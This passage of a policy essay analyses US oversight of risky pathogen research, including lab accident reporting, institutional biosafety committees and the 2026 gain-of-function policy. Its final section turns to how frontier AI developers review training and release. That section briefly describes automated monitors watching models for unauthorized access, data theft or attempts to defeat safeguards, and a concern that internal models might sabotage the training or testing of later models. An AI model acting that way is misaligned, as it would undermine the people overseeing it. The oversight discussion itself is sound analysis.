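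The CDC could close the laboratory and the health department could impose a fine because a statute covered *Brucella*. For a pathogen not on the select agent list, the main federal penalty would have been the loss of NIH funding. Even with the statute, the inspectors relied on the university to report infections, and they learned the full story only because an activist in the same state kept requesting documents.

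### Two disputes at the University of Wisconsin

Hammond, Lynn Klotz and The Intercept, a news outlet, later obtained more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents on laboratory accidents from 2004 to 2021. Most described minor events such as animal bites, needle sticks and broken equipment, but some described infections. The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols* (2022) found that NIH usually answered a report with a brief thank-you email and occasionally asked for corrective action. In the cases The Intercept examined, NIH had threatened the funding of only one laboratory, run by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two disputed H5N1 studies.

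In November 2013 two people in Kawaoka's laboratory had accidents with modified H5N1 viruses. One was a spill and the other, a week apart, was a needle stick. Neither carried a high risk of infection, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported both. While following up, NIH learned that the university planned to quarantine all exposed staff at home, even if they might have inhaled the virus. Kawaoka had earlier told NIH that he had a designated quarantine apartment. NIH wrote that it had "significant concerns" and threatened to suspend or terminate his grant. The university then arranged to use a hospital isolation room for high-risk exposures.

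Steven Ackerman, the university's vice chancellor for research, later called this correspondence "straightforward". In *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety*, Ackerman (2023) is right that home quarantine was acceptable for the needle stick itself, but a threat to end a grant is more than a routine clarification. Rebecca Moritz, who worked in the university's biosafety office at the time, thought NIH had overreacted because of the political argument over gain-of-function research. Tucker denied that politics played any part.

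Rocco Casagrande, who led the Gryphon study, complained that NIH's responses could be "guns blazing" or very muted and asked what the standard was. A university that cannot predict how NIH will react has less reason to report an ambiguous accident. The public also did not hear about either of the two accidents when the news might have mattered most. One came to light about 18 months later, when the 2014 funding pause was already under way, and the other only in 2021.

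The dispute about late notice concerns an incident on December 9, 2019. A trainee was watching two senior scientists take samples from ferrets in an H5N1 experiment when the air hose of the trainee's respirator came loose for a few seconds. The university's account, UW–Madison's *Dec. 9, 2019*, and Ackerman's two statements give this sequence:

- December 9: The laboratory tells the university official responsible for select agents, who notifies the Federal Select Agent Program and the chair of the IBC. The trainee goes into quarantine while staff gather the facts.
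- Within days: Kawaoka tells his program officer at NIAID.
- December 19: The laboratory sends a written summary.
- January 2020: University staff discuss the incident with NIH's Office of Science Policy, which recommends a formal report.
- February 10: The university submits the report. The full IBC hears about the incident at its February meeting.
- March 27: NIH replies that the university's actions "appear appropriate".

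In April 2023 the journalist Alison Young described the incident in *USA Today*, and seven Republican members of Congress from Wisconsin demanded an explanation from federal health officials. In their letter, reproduced in WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher and Colleagues* (2023), they stressed that two months had passed before the formal report. Ackerman (2023), in *Responding to Congressional inquiry related to oversight of research*, answered that immediate notice was unnecessary because the incident was neither an exposure nor a potential exposure. The infected ferrets were in filtered cages, the staff had disinfected the work area, and the hose was loose so briefly that the trainee was still breathing filtered air.

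The university has the better argument on safety, but its case is weaker on notifying NIH. The rule on potential exposures exists so that NIH hears about uncertain cases, and this case must have seemed uncertain at first, because the trainee went into quarantine. When university staff decided that no potential exposure had occurred, they also decided that NIH's policy office did not need to know at once. Still, the university told the CDC immediately and NIAID within days, so it is hard to accuse it of a cover-up.

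The IBC was barely involved. Its chair knew, but the university's safety officials and medical advisers made the decision, and the other committee members heard about it two months later. GAO had urged officials in 2007 to clarify the meaning of "exposure", and the members of Congress were still asking for the definition 16 years later.

### Judging the decisions themselves

Minutes and accident reports are good evidence of whether a committee met, what it put on record and how quickly the institution told the government, but poor evidence of whether the committee's decisions were sound. A committee can keep excellent minutes while approving a dangerous experiment, or discuss a project thoroughly and write down one line. Accident reports are also hard to compare between institutions, because a university with many reports may have careless staff or staff who report everything.

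In October 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York City area for minutes and permission to attend meetings. After six weeks none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent them and invited a reporter, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. But the three meetings that Undark observed were serious. At one, members debated which of two containment levels a study needed. At Columbia University, which had at first turned the reporter away, a community member questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS viruses had adequate procedures for keeping them apart. The sample is small and includes only institutions that were willing to admit a reporter, but it shows that a committee can be reluctant to share its records and still do careful work.

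A proper test would give the same applications to several committees, without telling them what the others decided, and compare the results. The re-evaluation at Virginia Tech could have been a rough version of this if someone had published how many of the earlier approvals changed.

### The case for local review

A local committee knows things that a federal panel would struggle to learn from an application, such as whether a laboratory is short of staff or whether its head tends to ignore advice, and its members can easily visit the laboratory to check. Adelman's experience at Virginia Tech convinced him that a committee can work well if it has a committed chair and strong support from the university. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, argued that institutions have good reasons to want a strong committee, because a weak one can get them into trouble in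 many ways. Weak programs were rare in her experience, which is hard to reconcile with the surveys, though her clients may have been the institutions that cared most about biosafety.

Local review can also be quick. Companies that run committees for a fee advertise their speed, and one of them, Advarra, aims to review a proposal within six business days. By 2022, three such companies ran more than 1,000 IBCs, mostly for clinics and biotechnology firms. But Advarra's core experts each sit on hundreds of committees, so they can hardly know every site, and critics worry that a company known for refusing proposals would lose customers. Advarra says its members' pay does not depend on their decisions.

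The best evidence on trust comes from Boston and Cambridge, where city governments also supervise the research. Anyone doing recombinant DNA work there must have an IBC, whether or not the NIH funds the work, and in Boston a city committee must approve all research at the two highest biosafety levels. Sam Lipson, who chairs the Cambridge committee, recalled meeting two people who had distributed flyers about supposed bioweapons research near MIT. He explained how the city regulated laboratories and invited them to join an IBC. They declined, and he never heard from them again.

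Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, doubted that the city's rules necessarily made anyone safer, and said the delays could frustrate scientists. The dispute over the university's hybrid coronavirus also showed a limit of local review. Two local bodies approved the work, but neither was responsible for deciding whether it needed federal ePPP review.

Knowledge of the laboratory is a good reason to keep a committee on site, but it doesn't rule out outside checks on the committee. Richard Ebright, who had served on the Rutgers IBC for 20 years and thought it worked well, still wanted an independent federal agency to monitor biosafety and enforce the rules.

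### Publishing the minutes

NIH dealt with the secrecy in 2025 by requiring institutions to post the approved minutes of every meeting held since June 1 of that year on a public website. NIH also now publishes the name and role of every committee member. According to a template from NIH (2025), institutions can still redact some sensitive details from the minutes, but not the members' names.

Anyone can now repeat Hammond's survey without sending faxes or waiting six weeks, and a committee that never meets will be easy to spot. But publication may also do harm. Biosafety experts had warned Undark that activists might target scientists and that some details could help a thief or an attacker. The health department had kept the names of its own P3CO reviewers secret because staff had received threats, but university committee members no longer have that protection. Members might also say less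 in meetings, or write blander minutes, if they expect hostile readers.

### The draft biosafety policy of August 2026

NIH's larger reform would replace the *Guidelines* altogether. The table draws on NIH's own comparison of the current rules with the draft.

| | Current *Guidelines* | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Biomedical laboratory research with any biohazard, including natural pathogens and toxins |
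| What institutions file | Committee registration, updated yearly | A written assurance of compliance, which NIH must approve and which lasts four years |
| Accidents at levels 3 and 4 | Immediate notice of overt or potential exposures | Reports of all incidents |
| Accidents at level 2 | Immediate notice of overt exposures | Reports if someone needs treatment specific to the agent |
| Public access to accident reports | By freedom of information request | On the institution's website |
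| Low-risk experiments | No delegated review | One member or a small group may approve certain types |

At any biosafety level, institutions would also have to tell NIH about confirmed or potential laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community, and violations such as working without IBC approval.

The wider scope would close the gap that made Hammond's results hard to interpret, because committees could no longer limit themselves to recombinant DNA. It would also bring natural pathogens such as *Brucella* under NIH's rules at institutions that take NIH money. And it would prevent another argument like the one over the loose hose in Wisconsin, because a laboratory would have to report any incident at that level of containment, whether or not its staff thought anyone had been exposed.

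Some requirements would become lighter. Institutions would normally handle a bite or scratch from an animal at level 2 themselves, though they would still have to post the report. One or two committee members could approve certain low-risk experiments on their own, which counted as a violation in the earlier surveys. NIH would have to approve only the first request to study a given high-risk agent at lower containment, and committees could approve later ones. This partly satisfies microbiologists who, according to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), wanted local biosafety officers to have more authority. If committees spend less time on routine work, they may have more for dangerous projects.

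Public accident reports could be the most useful change. Under NIH's *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026), institutions would write the reports in lay language as far as possible, and the reports would be published with NIH's final response. Outsiders could then see whether NIH treats similar accidents alike. The Intercept needed thousands of pages of records to find that out. But GAO listed publicity among the reasons institutions fail to report accidents, so some laboratories may become more tempted to decide that no accident occurred.

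The four-year assurance looks weaker. An institution would promise to comply and give NIH information about its policies, but it could have good policies and a committee that exists mainly on paper. Routine inspections would be the obvious way to check whether the committee functions, but NIH's comparison does not mention them. The new policy would still not bind a company with no NIH money, and NIH has asked the public how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily.

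NIH planned to publish the final policy in fall 2026, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) timeline. No final version appears to have come out yet, and the details may change in response to the comments. The draft gives institutions six months to prepare after publication, and the comment period ended on October 19, so the new rules could not take effect before spring 2027.

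## The 2026 policy: an independent panel, a ban and the limits of funding conditions

The White House approved a new policy on July 20, 2026, and released it on July 28. The 12-page document changes almost every stage of federal review. It replaces the DURC policies of 2012 and 2014, the 2017 guidance behind the P3CO framework, and the 2024 policy that NIH never put into practice. It bars federal money for some experiments, creates a single review panel for the whole government, and makes scientists accountable in writing for how they classify their own work. Like the rules it replaces, it works mainly through conditions on federal funding.

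### Seven outcomes and a test of consequences

An experiment has to meet two tests to count as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, which the U.S. government sets out in the policy and which are condensed here:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting useful immunity to it, or weakening a vaccine against it
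- making it resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences."

The outcomes apply to any biological agent or toxin, not only the 15 on the DURC list. The mousepox experiment, which the DURC policies would probably have missed, would meet the first test because it made a vaccine less effective. A footnote also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

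Without the second test, the list would include much ordinary biology. The May 2025 executive order had a similar test but never defined it. The new policy defines the consequences as substantial damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One of its examples is a disease that spreads uncontrollably and fills hospitals until the health system cannot function properly. A coronavirus could meet this test, although the P3CO framework arguably left coronaviruses out. The damage can also come from an information hazard, so reviewers can consider the danger of publishing a result as well as that of an accident.

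The definition still leaves a lot to judgment. It defines "significant negative" consequences as "substantially negative" ones, gives no threshold for deaths or financial losses, and requires only that the research "could" cause them. Two careful reviewers could disagree about a study of drug resistance in tuberculosis, for example, so the definition leaves unclear whether the tuberculosis studies that NIH suspended in 2025 can resume.

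### Barred, or sent for review?

Research is "potential DGOF" if it "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. A federal agency may fund potential DGOF research after the new panel reviews it, but may never fund DGOF research. The two categories differ mainly in how likely the outcome is.

The 2026 policy explains its trigger for review, unlike the P3CO framework. Research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood." This excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A 20% chance of making a dangerous virus more transmissible would clearly qualify.

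But the policy does not define "substantial risk," the phrase that separates work the panel may clear from work that no agency may fund. Two scientists who both put a project's risk at 20% could disagree about whether it is forbidden or can go to the panel. The American Society for Microbiology called the distinction "ambiguous as written" in a statement the day after the policy's release (ASM, 2026).

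The policy's passage on risk mitigation plans also supports the complaint. Scientists who propose potential DGOF research must write such a plan, which the policy describes as "not a plan on how to allow for" DGOF or potential DGOF research. Yet the policy allows agencies to fund potential DGOF research. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, sensibly interprets the passage to mean that scientists must use the plan to change their experiments so that no DGOF research takes place.

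No panel has yet ruled on a case, but earlier disputes give some idea of which cases would be easy to classify.

| Earlier research | Listed outcome | What reviewers would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 in ferrets, 2011 | Greater transmissibility | Probably little, since the scientists sought the outcome and the virus could threaten people |
| MERS in mice, 2014 | Change in host range | Whether a virus adapted to mice could cause wide harm |
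| Mousepox, 2001 | Weaker vaccine | Whether fears about smallpox make a mouse virus dangerous to society |
| Boston coronavirus hybrid, 2022 | Possibly greater harm | Which parent virus to compare it with |

The ban also ends the case-by-case weighing of benefits against risks that P3CO reviewers did. For DGOF research, the government has decided in advance that the benefits never justify the risks. However, a footnote to the definition calls for weighing any contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm. A reviewer might therefore conclude that a valuable experiment is not DGOF, which would bring back case-by-case judgment.

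### From the scientist's attestation to the panel

The lead scientist must attest in writing before she applies, so referral no longer depends only on agency staff noticing a risky proposal. She must also keep checking the work after it begins. If it develops the potential to become DGOF, she should stop, analyze the risks with her university and tell the agency. The Boston dispute had shown that experiments conceived after a grant is awarded needed a clear rule.

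The university's new committee, the institutional review entity, begins with an initial risk-benefit analysis. If the agency is seriously considering the project, the committee then does a full assessment and writes the mitigation plan with the scientist. Someone at the university must therefore consider whether the work should happen at all, a question that the early reviews of the H5N1 experiments did not cover.

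The committee does not remove the conflict of interest in local review. Its members may not have a personal conflict with the project, but they work for or advise the institution that wants the grant, and they write the assessment with the applicant. If the panel relied on that assessment alone, it would be judging the project on the applicant's evidence. But the panel can ask for more information, and it must give intelligence, defense and law enforcement agencies a chance to contribute.

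The CITI Program also found that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need a committee. One section requires a committee at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with DGOF potential, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life-science money. A small college that uses federal money only to study wildflowers would need a new five-member committee under the broader wording but not the narrower one.

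The agency checks the attestations for every proposal it is considering, looks for cases that scientists missed, and sends potential DGOF proposals to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB). The agency still decides which proposals to refer, but it has the scientist's written answer to work from. The panel is supposed to receive attestations too, whereas the P3CO group saw only what the agencies referred.

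The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 days. Scientists had good reason to want a deadline, since the two flu projects referred to the P3CO group in 2018 were not funded until 2019. But the deadline applies only "to the extent practicable", and the 90 days begin when the panel receives the review materials. They do not include the time a university needs to prepare those materials or an agency takes to decide afterward.

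Agency heads can request a faster review, within 30 days, if the benefits exceed the risks and the work is either necessary to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security. This urgent review replaces the P3CO framework's blanket exemptions, as the NSABB advised in 2023, although the policy includes a commitment not to prohibit essential medical products.

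### Auditing the scientists who answer no

Attestations are only useful if someone checks the negative ones. No outside body checked the proposals that NIH chose not to refer under the P3CO framework, but the ITPRB may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year.

Suppose scientists wrongly answer no on ten proposals in a year, and the panel recognizes every mistake it sees. If it audits a quarter of the attestations, the chance that it finds at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. If it audits 1%, the chance falls to about 10%. The policy caps audits at 25% of attestations but sets no minimum, so the panel could audit none and still comply. Everyone who applies for federal life-science money has to submit an attestation, so even a 1% sample could be a lot of work, and the policy does not mention a budget or staff.

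The drafting could weaken the audits further. Agencies must give the panel attestations "on all potential DGOF research" and risky international proposals. Read literally, this covers only proposals that somebody has already flagged. The audit clause refers to "all negative attestations," so the panel is probably meant to receive those too, and agencies should confirm this in their guidance. Publishing the number of mistakes the panel finds would also help. The policy requires an annual public report on the panel's recommendations, but not on its audits.

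### Five years without federal funds

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The EcoHealth case had shown how slow enforcement could be. The 2026 policy requires agencies to write the penalties into every award. Agencies must also state that compliance is "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against obtaining government money by false statements. A university that certified a false answer could therefore be sued as well as lose a grant.

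The five-year penalty for deliberate deception can also apply to a scientist who fails "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research." The CITI Program notes that penalties are not automatic, and agencies may well be lenient with honest mistakes. Still, a scientist with a borderline project has an incentive either to report everything, which could overwhelm the panel, or to drop the experiment. Agencies could follow GAO's earlier advice to study accidents without assigning blame, and promise not to penalize anyone who stops work and reports promptly in good faith.

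### A panel that can only recommend

The ITPRB's membership should be easier to examine than that of the P3CO group, whose members the health department never disclosed. The new panel must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Together, the members must cover fields including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. On a web page about the policy, the U.S. government promises a "public-facing" body that will evaluate dangerous research impartially. Naming members could expose them to threats, but it lets outsiders judge the panel's expertise.

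The annual public report is another improvement. Marc Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus in a *New York Times* interview (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information. The ITPRB's report may only partly address that concern, because the panel must leave out anything that could compromise security, business secrets or personal information.

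The panel's independence is less clear. Because it serves the whole government, it should be less attached to a particular grant than NIAID's own referral committee was. But the funding agencies set it up, and their officials can be members. The policy does not specify the panel's size, who appoints its members, who chairs it, or how long members serve. The panel writes its own charter and review criteria. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table." The unchecked referrals under P3CO are a fair answer to her first question, but the second has no public answer yet.

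As under the P3CO framework, the agency that wants to fund the work makes the final decision. If the ITPRB concluded that a project was DGOF and the agency disagreed, the ban would seem to forbid the grant, but the policy names nobody to settle the dispute. The public might learn of the dispute from the panel's annual report, perhaps after the experiment had begun.

This may matter less in practice than it seems. The P3CO group could also only make recommendations, yet no project it reviewed went ahead unchanged. The larger failure was probably in deciding which projects the group would review, and the attestations and audits address that more directly than a binding vote would.

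### The missed deadlines

The policy gives two different deadlines for agency guidance. Section 1 gives department heads 180 days to issue "implementation guidance" specific to their department's mission. Section 4 gives funding agencies 120 days to issue "oversight implementation guidance to research institutions." These could be two documents, one on an agency's own procedures and one for universities, but the policy does not explain how they relate. Counting from July 20, the main dates are:

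| Deadline | Task | Section of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 (90 days) | Agencies establish the ITPRB | 4 |
| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance to research institutions | 4 |
| January 16, 2027 (180 days) | Department heads issue guidance for their own departments | 1 |
| January 16, 2027 (180 days) | Institutions set up review entities and train researchers | 4 |

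By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have announced the ITPRB's members or charter, and NIH did not appear to have issued its guidance. Both deadlines had passed, even if counted from the policy's release on July 28, as Cobb (2026) does in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of biology societies. Counting from the release makes each deadline eight days later.

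The research that NIH suspended in 2025 stays on hold until both the guidance and the panel exist. NIH cited the 120-day deadline in its July notice, but Section 1 ties the end of the suspension to the guidance due within 180 days. On that reading, the government could keep the projects on hold until mid-January 2027, about 19 months after NIH suspended them, without missing the guidance deadline. Universities could add to the delay, since they must have their own procedures in place before they can send potential DGOF proposals to an agency.

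### The case for a ban and the case against it

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to support, whatever scientists might learn from them. In the HHS announcement, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said officials were replacing "weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards." In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In a newspaper article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he added that the whole biomedical field must monitor its risks and that scientists, institutions and funders would be accountable for reporting them.

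A ban has two advantages over the P3CO criteria. Scientists cannot avoid it by narrowing their research question, as Lipsitch feared they would with the test for safer methods, and reviewers do not have to estimate risks and benefits that nobody can estimate reliably. If the worst possible result is severe enough, refusing to fund the experiment is a reasonable response to that uncertainty.

Critics mostly object to how much research the ban might cover. ASM supports strong oversight but thinks that stopping such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Shahbaz Salehi, who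 directs infection prevention at a California hospital, made a similar argument to Infection Control Today.

Gigi Gronvall's claim that the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research is hard to test, and officials deny it. Her worry that the policy would deter low-risk work is more convincing, because vague definitions and five-year penalties both give researchers reason to be cautious. The better laboratories Segal recommends would reduce accidents but not the misuse of published results.

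Lipsitch's position shows that one can support tighter control without supporting broad wording. He cautiously welcomed the May 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while several other experts warned that its language could restrict low-risk studies with large benefits. The 2026 policy keeps much of that language. A ban on a few clearly defined experiments would be easier to defend, and the ITPRB could move toward one by publishing examples of work it does and does not consider DGOF.

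### Research with private money

The policy acknowledges that only new legislation could stop all DGOF research in the United States. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight. The only penalty for refusing is that they may later become ineligible for federal grants and contracts, which matters little to a company that never wants them. The Federal Select Agent Program would still apply to such a company if it held a listed pathogen.

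Universities that do take federal money must check all their life-science research against the definitions, including projects funded by private donors or the universities themselves, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work to their main federal funder once a year. Boston University would have had to report its hybrid coronavirus experiment if it met either definition. But the policy doesn't require universities to get the panel's approval for privately funded work, or even to stop DGOF research that they find. And because the reports are annual, the government might not learn of an experiment until it was over.

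An interagency working group is supposed to explore rules or legislation for private research. DNA synthesis, which means making genetic material to order, has a similar gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the executive branch has designed a workable screening system for federally funded science and that Congress needs to extend it to everyone else.

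### Foreign laboratories

The policy makes the terms for US-funded research abroad much stricter. Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern," or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern. The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries draw up the lists. For other countries, an agency must assess the risk and make sure the laboratory meets American safety standards. The policy allows high-risk work where oversight is inadequate after a risk assessment, although Bhattacharya's announcement described the policy as prohibiting such work.

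These rules solve part of the EcoHealth problem, because NIH could no longer pay a laboratory on the list through an American nonprofit. They also stop harmless collaborations with that laboratory, since the ban covers all life-science research, not only work on dangerous pathogens. For partners in other countries, the policy does not require copies of original laboratory records, which NIH asked for in the Wuhan case and never got.

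Foreign scientists who take no American money can carry on as before. The policy "encourages global cessation" of DGOF research, and HHS has called on other governments to join the effort. If American funders withdraw from a laboratory that continues the work with other money, they contribute less to the danger but lose the influence that their grant gave them.

### Designs that exist only on a computer

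The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent and the resulting work would be DGOF or potential DGOF.

This line is reasonable because a computer model cannot infect anyone, and biologists use modeling for a great deal of harmless and valuable work. The NSABB drew a similar line in 2023. But a design can still be an information hazard, which the policy elsewhere counts as a possible source of serious harm. Someone without federal funding could use a published design to make the agent without having to send a proposal to anyone.

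Advances in AI make the exception more important. Nextgov reports that executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA orders. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. The policy's response is modest. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, with no stated deadline and no power to review a project. A private company that trains an AI model on biological data would usually fall outside the policy, both because it has no federal grant and because it makes no organism.

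### A board created by statute

In March 2025, senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would put the reviewers outside the funding agencies. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency. The president would appoint its nine members without regard to party, and each could serve at most two four-year terms. They would include an executive director and, from outside government, five scientists and two national security experts.

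The board would also have more power than the ITPRB. Robert Redfield, a former CDC director, and Robert Moffit of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had argued for moving final authority over risky grants from NIH to an independent commission. They support the bill in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (2026) because its board would decide whether agencies could fund the work. Congress can give the board this power because it can change who has legal authority over a grant. A law would also be harder to undo than a White House policy like the one President Trump set aside in 2025.

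The bill defines gain-of-function research as an experiment that "may enhance" the transmissibility or virulence of a high-consequence pathogen. It names these pathogens, including most influenza A viruses, the groups of coronaviruses that contain SARS and MERS, Ebola virus and the plague bacterium. Any other pathogen qualifies if it would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease, and the board could add more by majority vote. This definition would give scientists a clearer starting point than the 2026 policy's test of societal consequences, and it would probably exclude most tuberculosis research.

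Some old problems would remain. Agencies would still refer proposals to the board, so the board too could miss research that agencies failed to recognize. The bill's definition of dual-use research also relies on "reasonably anticipated," the phrase GAO criticized in the P3CO framework. The board would review only proposed federal funding, so privately funded laboratories would stay outside its authority.

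The Senate homeland security committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner version of Redfield and Moffit's article. As of February 2026, the full Senate had still not voted on it, and Representative Morgan Griffith was sponsoring a companion bill in the House. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

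## How decisions to train and release frontier models are reviewed now

In the United States, a company can train a frontier AI model without government permission and release it without approval from an outside panel. The company makes these decisions under a safety framework that it wrote and can change. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now regulate parts of the process, mainly by requiring developers to assess risks, publish their frameworks and report accidents.

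### Who makes the decision

The three leading American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

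| Developer | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report with test results, safeguards and a judgment on whether benefits justify risks | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | The CEO or someone the CEO designates |
| Google DeepMind | Test results and, at critical levels, a written argument that the model is safe enough | An internal Launch Review forum, for releases |

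At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, normally learn of a decision after the CEO and the officer have made it, but they must approve it if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by its executives. Google (2026) names the forum that approves its releases, but outsiders know less about how it works. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and says it still relies on internal judgment.

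Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was firmer. It committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

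Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors can all make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Limiting the commitments this way makes some sense, since one company's pause does not stop the others. But Anthropic itself judges how close its competitors are, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. In a close race with careless competitors, neither commitment would apply, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

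### Starting a training run

Reviewers have the least evidence before training, because the model does not exist yet. They have to rely on tests of earlier models and forecasts of what more training will add. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions, but the policy does not require a Risk Report before each training run.

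OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the "High" level. At "Critical", the highest threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, and it calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

OpenAI had to apply this rule in the summer of 2026. On August 7 it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It was also responding to a July security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run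 was still on hold while staff ran smaller tests.

OpenAI also introduced closer monitoring of training and evaluations in which capable models use tools. Automated detectors look for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and the system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

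The pause shows that a developer can interrupt expensive work when it sees a danger. However, some Astra training continued under tighter security. This fell short of the halt that the framework describes, unless the new security rules count as the safeguards it calls for. OpenAI did not explain how it had interpreted the rule. It also chose how long to pause and what evidence it would need to resume. It has since released models in the Astra line.

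### Using a model inside the company

Developers often use a new model on their own code and research before releasing it. A model with this access could do harm even if it is never released. Anthropic's main concern is that it might sabotage the training or testing of later models. The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes a review before internal use and assesses an unreleased system called Model 2.

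The public may not hear about such a model for some time. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days but can keep using the model in the meantime. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover large-scale internal use of models that reach certain thresholds for AI research.

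Internal use matters most when models speed up AI research, because new dangers could then appear faster than reviewers can assess them. A company reaches Anthropic's threshold for this if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double the pace, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

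How much AI speeds up progress is hard to measure, since nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without it. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the finding was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

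The difference affects whether outside review is required. Anthropic must have an outsider review a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Because the company based its finding on expected progress, it could argue that no current model has triggered the requirement. But it has already invited outside reviewers voluntarily, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review at any time.

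### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

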